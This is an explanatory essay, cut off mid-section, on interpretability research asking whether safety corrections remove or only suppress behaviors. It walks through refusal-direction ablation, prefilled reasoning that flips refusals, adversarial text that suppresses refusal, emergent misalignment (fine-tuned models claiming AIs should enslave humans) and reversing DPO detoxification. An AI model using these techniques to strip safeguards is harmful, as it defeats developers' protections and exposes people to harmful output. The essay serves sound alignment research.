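# What a language model's internal activations show about whether a correction removed a behavior or suppressed it

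## Removal, suppression and what can be measured inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gets most of its knowledge from training on a very large body of text, and developers then train it further to shape its behavior. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this later stage, post-training, into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning towards answers that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers use some of this training to stop a behavior. For example, they may teach the model to refuse requests for help with a crime, or to drop a hostile persona it learned earlier. The model's outputs then improve, but the source of the old outputs may remain. Researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers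 it computes while producing a reply.

Two chat models can refuse the same hundred harmful requests for different reasons. One may have lost the tendency to comply, while the other still has it but learned something later that blocks it. A tester who reads only the replies can't tell the two apart. The difference matters when something disturbs the block, such as an unusual prompt, further training, or an edit to the weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) by someone who has downloaded the model.

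### Correction, capability and disposition

A *correction* here is any training or editing step that developers take to stop a model from showing an unwanted behavior. A *capability* is what a model can do if something leads it to, whether or not it tends to. A *disposition* is a tendency to behave a certain way across a range of inputs. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls dispositions propensities. A model can have either without the other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes failures that come from a system's tendencies and not from any lack of ability. A model that could write a convincing phishing email but never does has the capability without the disposition, which is usually what developers want from a correction.

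The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass inside packing material. The glass won't break if someone strikes it, yet many philosophers hold that it is still disposed to break and that the packing only "masks" the disposition. Others reply that the packed glass has only a disposition to break when struck *without* the packing. The dispute is harder to settle for language models because the packing is separate from the glass, whereas a model's weights hold both the tendency and what blocks it. Philosophers also disagree about whether an object's own internal properties can mask its dispositions.

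Defining removal and suppression by how hard it is to bring the behavior back avoids most of these problems. A correction *removed* the behavior if bringing it back is as hard as installing it in a matched model that never had it. The correction *suppressed* the behavior if bringing it back is easier than that.

Testers can try to bring a behavior back in two broad ways, behavioral elicitation and retraining. Behavioral elicitation changes only the model's inputs, for instance by assigning it a persona or writing the opening of a reply for it to continue. If the behavior returns, the model can still produce it, but if it doesn't, the tester learns only that those particular inputs didn't work. Retraining changes the weights and gives a graded result, because the tester can count how many examples it takes to bring the behavior back.

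Many of the relevant experiments use *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. This setup is useful for studying corrections because the experimenters know when the behavior appeared and still have the model from before.

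Corrections that look equally good at first can differ in how well they withstand retraining. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which brought its misalignment rate to 29.5%. Fine-tuning on examples of safe answers then cut the rate to 3.83%, while a reinforcement-learning method cut it to 3.15%. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rate was 14.82% for the fine-tuned model and 6.28% for the one corrected with reinforcement learning.

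Even the larger rebound doesn't establish suppression in the sense above, because the original GPT-OSS-20B would also develop the bad behavior if someone trained it on 18,000 examples of insecure code. How much of the 14.82% is an old behavior returning rather than a new one forming depends on how fast the original model would have reached 14.82% under the same training.

### Why the comparison needs a matched model

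Capable models quickly learn skills related to what they already know, so learning speed alone is weak evidence that a skill was hidden in the model. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small chess models without the training signal for one skill, answering a check. When they later supplied that signal, the models reached a set level with under 1% of the training tokens that a network starting from random weights needed (3.1–7.5% counting a warm-up that contained none of the withheld examples). The rest of chess had already taught the models much of the skill, but an observer who saw only their speed could mistake this for a hidden skill. When Marosi and Antal substituted an equally difficult rule with scrambled move labels, the same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data.

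Marosi and Antal compared models that had never learned a skill with models that had learned it and then lost it. They produced the second group by withdrawing the training signal after the skill had formed, or by applying unlearning methods. Starting from the same measured performance, chess models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to learn it than models that had lost it needed to relearn it. Some of the unlearned models needed almost no retraining. When ordinary training resumed without any examples of the skill, models that had unlearned it by gradient ascent (training that pushes the model away from the right answers) recovered most of it within 12 steps, while models that had never had it barely improved.

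One can write the comparison as a ratio:

$$S = \frac{\text{training that a matched model without the history needs}}{\text{training that the corrected model needs}}$$

An $S$ of 1 means removal, and higher values make a stronger case for suppression. The idea dates back more than a century to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who observed that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect now known as savings. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) found savings in speech-recognition models that were trained on one language and then switched to another. In one case, accuracy in the first language fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% of a decoder that received shuffled input instead of real audio, so the language appeared to be gone. The models still relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never been trained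 on it.

Matching outputs, even very closely, doesn't bring $S$ to 1. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to copy the oracle's outputs until each agreed with it almost perfectly. When they then trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the randomly initialized network was about as slow as the oracle. The formerly bilingual model's weights had kept traces of its earlier training that comparing outputs would not have revealed.

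Removal and suppression are the ends of a scale, and real cases fall along it. Marosi and Antal's ratio ranged from 5 to 20 in chess, from 4 to 11 for a rule of chemical notation, and from only 0.8 to 2.7 for subject–verb agreement in ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues deliberately moved a model along the scale by shrinking the weights of a suppressed model, adding random noise, and then training the damaged model to copy the suppressed model's outputs. With more noise, the repair took more computation and the unwanted skill was harder to relearn.

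How well a correction withstands retraining also depends on the type of correction. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares unlearning methods, which aim to remove the influence of certain training data from a model, with safety training that teaches the model to decline questions about the same facts. The safety-trained models were quicker to stop giving the facts, but when retrained, they recovered the facts almost completely within a few steps. The unlearned models were more resistant to retraining.

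Nearly all of these matched comparisons, though, concern facts and capabilities, such as chess skill. They can't establish whether a *tendency*, such as hostility to the user, leaves savings of the same size.

### What can outlast a correction

After a correction stops a model from helping with fraud, the model may still contain information about how fraud works. It may also still have an internal representation of a fraudster, a pattern in its activations that appears when a con artist speaks in a story. And it may still tend to act like a fraudster when a user asks for financial advice. Only this tendency is a disposition in the sense used here.

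Developers often want a model to keep its knowledge of harmful subjects, since a model that knew nothing about fraud would be bad at warning people about it. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DANGERLENS* that a capable model can understand a hazardous procedure and still refuse to assist with it. They therefore distinguish harmful goals and methods from recognition of a hazard when they read a model's internal states, including in models that refuse similarly after different training.

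Models also normally have representations of bad characters, which they need to write a villain or recognize a manipulative message in a user's inbox. Finding such a representation after a correction is therefore consistent with the model having either lost or kept the tendency to act like such a character. Showing that a corrected model still knows how to commit fraud is even weaker evidence about what it is inclined to do.

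Complying with harmful requests and misbehaving more broadly are different tendencies that need to be measured separately. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models trained only to stop refusing. The models trained not to refuse complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misbehavior. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests but misbehaved elsewhere, so counting refusals would have missed the problem.

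### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in large models is thousands of entries long, and passes the vector through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes two contributions and adds them to the vector. One comes from attention, which draws on the tokens before it, and the other from a small network known as an MLP. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at layer $l$ as

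$$\tilde{x}^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}, \qquad x^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}^{(l)}).$$

The running total is called the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer and token is an *activation*. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so it is a convenient place to measure and to intervene.

A *direction* is a line through the space of possible activations along which some property of the input or output varies. Many researchers suspect that models represent a good number of concepts this way. The simplest recipe for finding a direction takes two sets of prompts, say harmful requests (set A) and harmless ones (set B), averages the activations on each, and subtracts:

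$$r = \mu_A - \mu_B.$$

Dividing $r$ by its own length gives $\hat{r}$, which has the same direction and length 1. *Ablation* sets the component of an activation along that direction to zero, and *steering* adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$\text{ablation: } x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x' = x + \alpha r.$$

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged $(3, 1)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. Then $r = (2, 0)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$. A new request produces the activation $x = (2.5, 0.8)$.

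- **Reading.** The component along the direction is $\hat{r}^{\mathsf{T}}x = 2.5$. The midpoint between the two averages is 2, so the request falls on the harmful side.
- **Ablating.** Subtracting $(2.5, 0)$ leaves $(0, 0.8)$. The second entry, which has nothing to do with the direction, stays as it was.
- **Steering.** With $\alpha = 1$ the activation becomes $(4.5, 0.8)$, and with $\alpha = -1$ it becomes $(0.5, 0.8)$.

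Harmless requests average 1 along this direction, so ablating to 0 pushes the activation past its usual harmless value to one the model may seldom produce. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, correct for this by adding the harmless average back, which here gives $(1, 0.8)$. On one recurrent model, plain ablation produced gibberish, while their corrected version produced coherent text. An experimenter who sees a behavior disappear after ablation therefore has to check that the model still works.

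Two further tools find or read directions in other ways. A *probe* is a simple classifier or readout that predicts a property from activations, usually after training on labeled examples while the model itself stays fixed. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts from a large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

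Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction, or *feature*, and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present. Researchers can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. A difference in means requires the researcher to choose the two sets of prompts beforehand, whereas an SAE can find a direction that nobody had thought to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites one such discovery, a "toxic persona" feature that predicts and controls emergent misalignment.

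### What each operation can show

A probe or SAE feature shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it, and it can mislead about where the information came from. Plantinga and colleagues trained probes to identify German speech sounds from the inner layers of models whose training had switched from German to French. In the early layers, these probes did better than probes on models trained only on French. But so did probes on control models that had switched from English to French, so part of what looked like memory of German was an effect of earlier training on any Germanic language. Marosi and Antal check for a different error by running the same probe on a random network, because a probe can extract some information from almost anything.

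Ablation shows whether a behavior depends on a direction. The natural control is to ablate random directions and check whether this changes the behavior as much. When Arditi and colleagues ablated a single direction in each of 13 open chat models, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, so refusal depended on that direction. If ablation leaves a behavior unchanged, the evidence is weaker, because the model may have another way to produce the behavior.

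Steering shows whether a direction in a model's activations can produce or reduce a behavior. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers at a rate of 40.7%. Steering it towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. This is a clear case of suppression because the weights did not change, so the model behaves as it did before once the steering stops.

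Steering a corrected model *towards* its old behavior is harder to interpret, because a large enough push along a direction might produce behavior that the model had no tendency towards. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a similar case as a counterpart to the packed glass. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck because someone nearby hates the sound of styrofoam and would tear the dish apart.

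Removal differs from suppression in how easily training brings the behavior back. None of these operations measures that, and their results can be only weakly related to it. In chess models that had never received the training signal for answering a check, Marosi and Antal deleted the part of the activations through which attacked squares influence king moves. Learning the skill then took only 2.9% more training than it did after they deleted a random part of the same size.

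## Deleting the refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and deleting one direction from a model's activations largely undoes that training. This suggests that refusal training adds a part that blocks answers to harmful requests and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. If so, the training suppresses harmful compliance without removing it. This interpretation depends on what behavior returns after the deletion and on whether the deleted direction is really a separate part of the model.

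### The 2024 experiment

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (weights). For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They repeated this at every layer and at several template tokens, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, to get many candidate directions. They tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind and kept one per model that reduced refusals when ablated, caused refusals when added, and otherwise changed the model as little as possible.

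The name "refusal direction" therefore describes only the direction's effect. Arditi and colleagues say that the direction could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

They then ablated the chosen direction while each model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted answers with stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was safe. In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut refusals from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. When they instead added the direction on 100 harmless requests, refusals increased. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

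Deleting the refusal direction barely changed most other abilities. Across tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the average loss was under 1%, though Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1% to 41.8% on school mathematics. All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where safety training might well affect a model's answers.

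Llama 2 fit this pattern less well. Its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) contains explicit safety rules. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated 7B model complied with 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one. For the ablated 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The same safety rules made little difference to ablated Qwen models. Llama 2 evidently had another way to refuse that the ablation left intact.

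### What the returned answers show

Ablating the refusal direction cannot teach a model anything about crime, because Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from requests alone, with no harmful answers, and ablation only removes a component from the model's activations. Whatever an ablated model writes about fraud must come from knowledge that refusal training left in the weights. Retraining gives less clear evidence. When they retrained Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, refusals also disappeared, but the examples might have taught the model some of what it then wrote.

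So the model still had the capability after the correction. However, the safety classifier checks whether a response is the kind of text that is harmful, not whether its instructions would work. The experiment therefore shows that the model can still write such texts, but it is weaker evidence of how expert they are.

A model can stop refusing without complying. After ablation, Llama-3 8B refused 1% of the time but gave safe answers 15% of the time, so some of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes the same effect in Gemma-2-9B. In one test, ablating a group of components of the refusal direction reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. The model deflected in another 15% of cases, by changing the subject or reframing the request, and the remaining 10% were neither refusals nor deflections.

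Ablation doesn't support the further inference from capability to a harmful disposition. A chat model is trained extensively to do what users ask, so once refusal is removed, that general helpfulness is enough to explain why it answers a harmful request. On this explanation, the harm comes from the request rather than from any harmful tendency in the model.

A model with a tendency to do harm should show it even when nobody asks for harm. Arditi and colleagues compared the original and ablated versions of Llama-3 8B on a random sample of harmless requests and could hardly tell the answers apart. They also gave both versions a list of five requests and asked which ones a model should reject. Both picked the same three, although the ablated model's reasons made little sense. These were small checks on one model, but the results are consistent with Betley and colleagues' finding that models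 trained only to stop refusing complied more without becoming broadly hostile.

An ablated model that answers most of 100 varied harmful requests does have a tendency to comply with them, and this is the tendency developers wanted to correct. It is still unclear whether refusal training suppressed that tendency, which would require the model to have had it before the training.

### What a base or helpful-only model would add

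Many chat models learn to be helpful and to refuse in the same rounds of training, so there may never have been an earlier version that followed instructions and also complied with harmful ones. If so, ablation would create a new combination of behaviors rather than restore an old disposition.

A *helpful-only* model, trained with the same recipe but without any examples of refusal, would provide the missing comparison. Suppose someone gave the same harmful requests to this model and to an ablated chat model. If the two complied equally often and in equal detail, refusal training probably did little beyond blocking the answers. If the ablated model gave weaker answers, either refusal training had changed more than whether the model refuses, or the ablation had damaged the model. If the ablated model was more prone to causing harm than the helpful-only model, the ablation itself would be a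 likely cause.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the correction suppressed the behavior. Showing that would also require a comparison model that had learned to follow instructions but had never complied with harmful ones, and a count of how many examples it takes to make each model comply.

Testing a *base model*, which has had only its initial training on text, can show whether the refusal direction existed before refusal training. Arditi and colleagues ran four base models on harmful and harmless requests and compared the activations with the refusal direction of the matching chat model. Activations from harmful requests aligned with that direction much more than activations from harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the representation already existed and that safety training repurposed it.

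Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached a different conclusion about OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developer publishes copies from many stages of training. He extracted one direction from the base model and another from the chat model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.155. That is about twice what he would expect by chance in such activations, but low enough for him to call the refusal mechanism mostly a product of later training.

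The two results are compatible. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, and the base model's averages for harmful and harmless requests differ by $(2, 13)$. The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 13^2}} \approx 0.15,$$

yet harmful requests still score 2 points higher than harmless ones along the chat model's direction. A base model can separate the two kinds of request along that direction even though most of the difference lies elsewhere. The two studies also used different models.

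It isn't settled whether base models start out compliant. Arditi and colleagues state that they don't refuse harmful requests, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Connor Kissane and others in which base models already refused a substantial share. If so, refusal training strengthened an existing tendency, and ablating the direction may remove some of the refusal the model learned from its original training text. An ablated chat model could then refuse less than the model did before the correction.

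### Recognizing harm and refusing are separate

Researchers usually find a refusal direction by comparing a model's activations on harmful requests, which it mostly refuses, with its activations on harmless ones, which it mostly answers. The direction could therefore track harm, refusal or both. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

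They read the activations of three chat models at two points, the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the reply. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model correctly refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it correctly answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled, meaning the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last template token, the mistakes grouped by refusal, so the same request resembled the harmless ones that the model had answered.

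The template tokens also affect how often models refuse. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama-3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%, Llama-2 7B refused 85.3% instead of 100%, and Qwen2-7B refused 81.3% instead of 98%.

Zhao and colleagues used the same averages to compute a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which were only weakly similar (about 0.1 in Llama 2). Adding either one could make Llama-3 8B refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. Because refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions did different things, the researchers designed a *reply-inversion* test in which the two directions should have opposite effects.

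The test adds a question after the user's request about whether the request could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The right answer for a harmless request is therefore "No", which also resembles a refusal.

- **Adding the harmfulness direction** to a harmless request should push the answer from "No" to "Certainly", if the direction changes how the model classifies the request.
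- **Adding the refusal direction** should leave the answer at "No", if the direction only makes the model more likely to produce words of refusal.

For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2-7B's answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues report similar results for their other models.

Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test on newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It also flipped 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's at first, but none when he matched the steering strength and added a random direction as a control. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama. He also found evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate in a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. Activations at the end of the request clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and the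 harmfulness and refusal directions had a similarity of only 0.16.

This separation makes the gate more plausible and places it after the point where the model represents harm. It also fits the results of undoing refusal training. Zhao and colleagues retrained a model on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its internal representation of their harmfulness hardly changed.

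In these experiments, the models detect harm and comply anyway because researchers broke the link between detecting harm and refusing, by ablation or by retraining. Their compliance therefore doesn't suggest indifference or malice, as it would in a person, or make them more sinister than a model that misses the harm altogether. The models keep the ability to recognize hazards, which developers want them to have in any case.

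Deleting the refusal direction affects other abilities more in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson reports that ablating it in OLMo-3 lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating it lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60.4%, whereas ablating random directions left it at about 74.7%. His other tests suggest that refusal in OLMo-3 responds mainly to a narrow signal of harm, while refusal in Llama draws more broadly on the model's moral representations, which may explain the difference. Deleting Llama's refusal direction therefore also changes abilities that developers want to keep. Because OLMo-3 refused only 25% of the time to begin with, it is a weaker test of how easily one can delete refusal.

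### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they reply. An ordinary chat model must in effect decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word, but a reasoning model can decide at any point in its chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested ablation on four open reasoning models. Three had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, had also been explicitly trained to consult safety policies in its reasoning.

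The researchers extracted one refusal direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. They ran each model on 487 harmful or borderline requests and scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance). The table gives the share of requests with an average score below 0.4, counting unfinished answers as 0.

| Model | No ablation | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the chain of thought |
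|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

These drops are large, but the results were weaker on a stricter test of 24 requests that all four models had consistently refused. The average score after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 depending on the model and the direction, and stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

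The ablation also did more damage than in ordinary chat models. Scores on difficult tests of mathematics, science and reasoning typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms. When the ablation used the direction from the end of the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of its outputs on the 24 requests, compared with 2.4% without the ablation. Some of its reasoning looped or turned into gibberish.

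Such damage weakens the case from ablation that the refusal direction acts as a gate. If the ablated model reasons worse in general, it may comply partly because it can no longer reason from a safety policy to a refusal. Its compliance would then be little evidence of what the model was like before safety training.

In a reasoning model, part of the gate may also be the model's own chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several chains of thought for each request and several answers from each chain. Once they fixed the chain of thought, the answers varied much less. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average spread of scores fell from 0.045 to 0.003. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning could be enough to determine the outcome, at least on requests where the model's behavior varied a lot. On one request for help with identity theft, the average score was 0.98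 when the reasoning began as though the model itself wanted to work out the answer, and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking for this.

Reblitz-Richardson changed whether GPT-OSS-20B refused requests by writing the start of its reasoning for it. An argument that the request was innocent led it to comply with 6 of 10 requests that it otherwise refused (5 of 10 on a second run), and an argument that the request was harmful made it refuse 7 of 7 harmless ones. The samples are small, but they show that refusal in this model can depend on the conclusion an argument supports. Deleting a direction is therefore one of several ways to change whether the model refuses.

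The reasoning also hints at the model's disposition. In two examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues print, the ablated GPT-OSS-20B interpreted a harmful request as innocent because the user might be a scientist or might be writing fiction, and then gave the harmful answer. Two examples are weak evidence, but they look more like misplaced helpfulness than a wish to do harm.

For the two DeepSeek models, it is unclear which correction the ablation undoes. Their developer documents no safety training for them beyond imitation of the larger model's outputs, and their refusals may have come from that imitation or from the models they started from.

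### One direction or many

Averaging two sets of activations always gives exactly one direction, whether or not the model uses only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched more widely. They used optimization to look for any direction that would cause refusal when added, prevent it when ablated, and leave harmless answers alone. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such directions. Each region is a *cone*, made up of all the combinations

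$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to one another and the $\lambda_i$ are not all zero. The cones had up to five dimensions, although more of the directions in them worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

The directions in a cone could still all act through a single mechanism. Directions at right angles don't necessarily act independently, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one such direction weakened another's presence in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, that ablating either direction must leave the other's presence unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together prevented more refusals, and ablating four or more prevented more than ablating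 the original single direction.

If ablating any one of several independent directions makes some refusals fail, refusal seems to depend on several of them at once, and they aren't simply backups for one another. But the optimization may have favored variants of the same mechanism, because its target answers came from models in which the researchers had already ablated the original direction. Optimization can also find a direction that disrupts refusal but normally plays no part in it. To check for this, the researchers looked for text that would suppress one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The text they found did so, and it got the model to comply 36% of the time, so ordinary inputs can affect at least one of these directions.

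Models refuse requests that are dangerous, but also ones that are incomplete, exceed their abilities, or treat them as human. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma-2-9B the directions were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. At the strength they report, every direction made that model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, and the directions mainly changed the style of refusal.

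Ablation brought out the differences better. The table shows how many previously refused requests in a mixed pool each model stopped refusing.

| Ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| From all 11 categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The Llama figure of 14.1% is far below the near-total loss of refusal that Arditi and colleagues saw in the same model. The two groups used different test requests and chose their directions differently, and these choices evidently matter a great deal. The success of the mixed direction suggests that the categories share a core. Joad and colleagues broke the directions down with sparse autoencoders and found a small set of features that recurred across categories and a larger number tied to particular styles or subjects.

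Many parts of a model can also contribute to a single direction. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal in OLMo-3 to its sources. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the effect he measured among the heads, the top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 to reach 80%. The MLPs also contributed. A refusal direction is therefore better understood as a place to intercept a signal from many sources than as a single component that refusal training added.

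Refusal could still be a gate, because a mechanism with many parts can block answers that the model remains able to give. But the many parts make a failed ablation hard to interpret. In Joad and colleagues' tests of Gemma-2-9B, ablating the safety direction eliminated only 1.8% of refusals, while ablating the mixed direction eliminated 81.1%. A tester who tried only the safety direction might have concluded that refusal training had removed the model's readiness to comply.

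## Comparing a model before and after correction

Ablating a direction shows what a corrected model can still do, but not what the correction changed. Researchers who also have the model from before the correction can compare the weights and activations of the two versions, a method known as *model diffing*. They often find that the parts that produced the old behavior are still there. But a model can lose a tendency while keeping the parts that once produced it, so the researchers who conclude from this finding that the correction only suppressed the behavior need more evidence.

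### Toxic text in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made an early comparison of this kind using GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019 that only continues text. They corrected it with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. DPO also penalizes the model for moving far from its original version.

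The researchers generated 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic, and training converged after about 6,000 pairs. They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out extremely toxic text. Average toxicity, scored from 0 to 1 by an automated tool, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

To see how this happened, they looked inside the MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 *neurons*, and its output is a sum over them:

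$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x).$$

Neuron $i$ has a *key vector* $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the incoming activation $x$, and a *value vector* $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into values close to zero.

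Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and searched for value vectors that pointed in a direction similar to the probe's. One of these vectors promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", and several others promote swear words. Subtracting just one of the vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors can influence what the model writes.

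DPO barely changed the model's weights. Every set of weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons were less active on the same prompts after DPO.

Many tiny changes to earlier layers explain this. Suppose a toxic neuron responds when $k \cdot x$ is above zero, and some prompt gives 0.3. If 1,000 neurons in earlier layers each change just enough to lower $k \cdot x$ by 0.0005, the value falls to −0.2 and the toxic neuron hardly responds. No single vector has changed noticeably, but together the changes have moved the activation out of the region where the toxic neuron responds.

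The earlier value vectors unexpectedly moved opposite to the overall shift in the residual stream. They still contribute to that shift because most of those neurons are nearly inactive on these prompts, and GPT-2's version of $\sigma$ gives inactive neurons a small *negative* output instead of zero. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the change. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small and widespread because of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

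To test their account, they made a simple change to seven vectors so that toxic neurons would activate more easily. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability without removing it. The evidence is good, because changing seven vectors could hardly have taught GPT-2 to produce toxic text.

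### A revised account of the same correction

Toxic neurons explain only a small part of what DPO does. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues repeated the correction on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, a technique called *activation patching*. If DPO worked by quieting these neurons, the patch should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO did.

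Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

Yang and colleagues therefore measured how much every MLP neuron contributes to toxicity, by taking the component of its output along the probe's toxicity direction. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less. The rest contributed more, but the decreases outweighed these increases, so toxicity fell.

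The neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO fall into four groups, based on whether their value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. A neuron with a negative activation adds the reverse of its value vector, so it can add a little toxicity even if that vector points away from toxicity. The last two columns give each group's share of these neurons.

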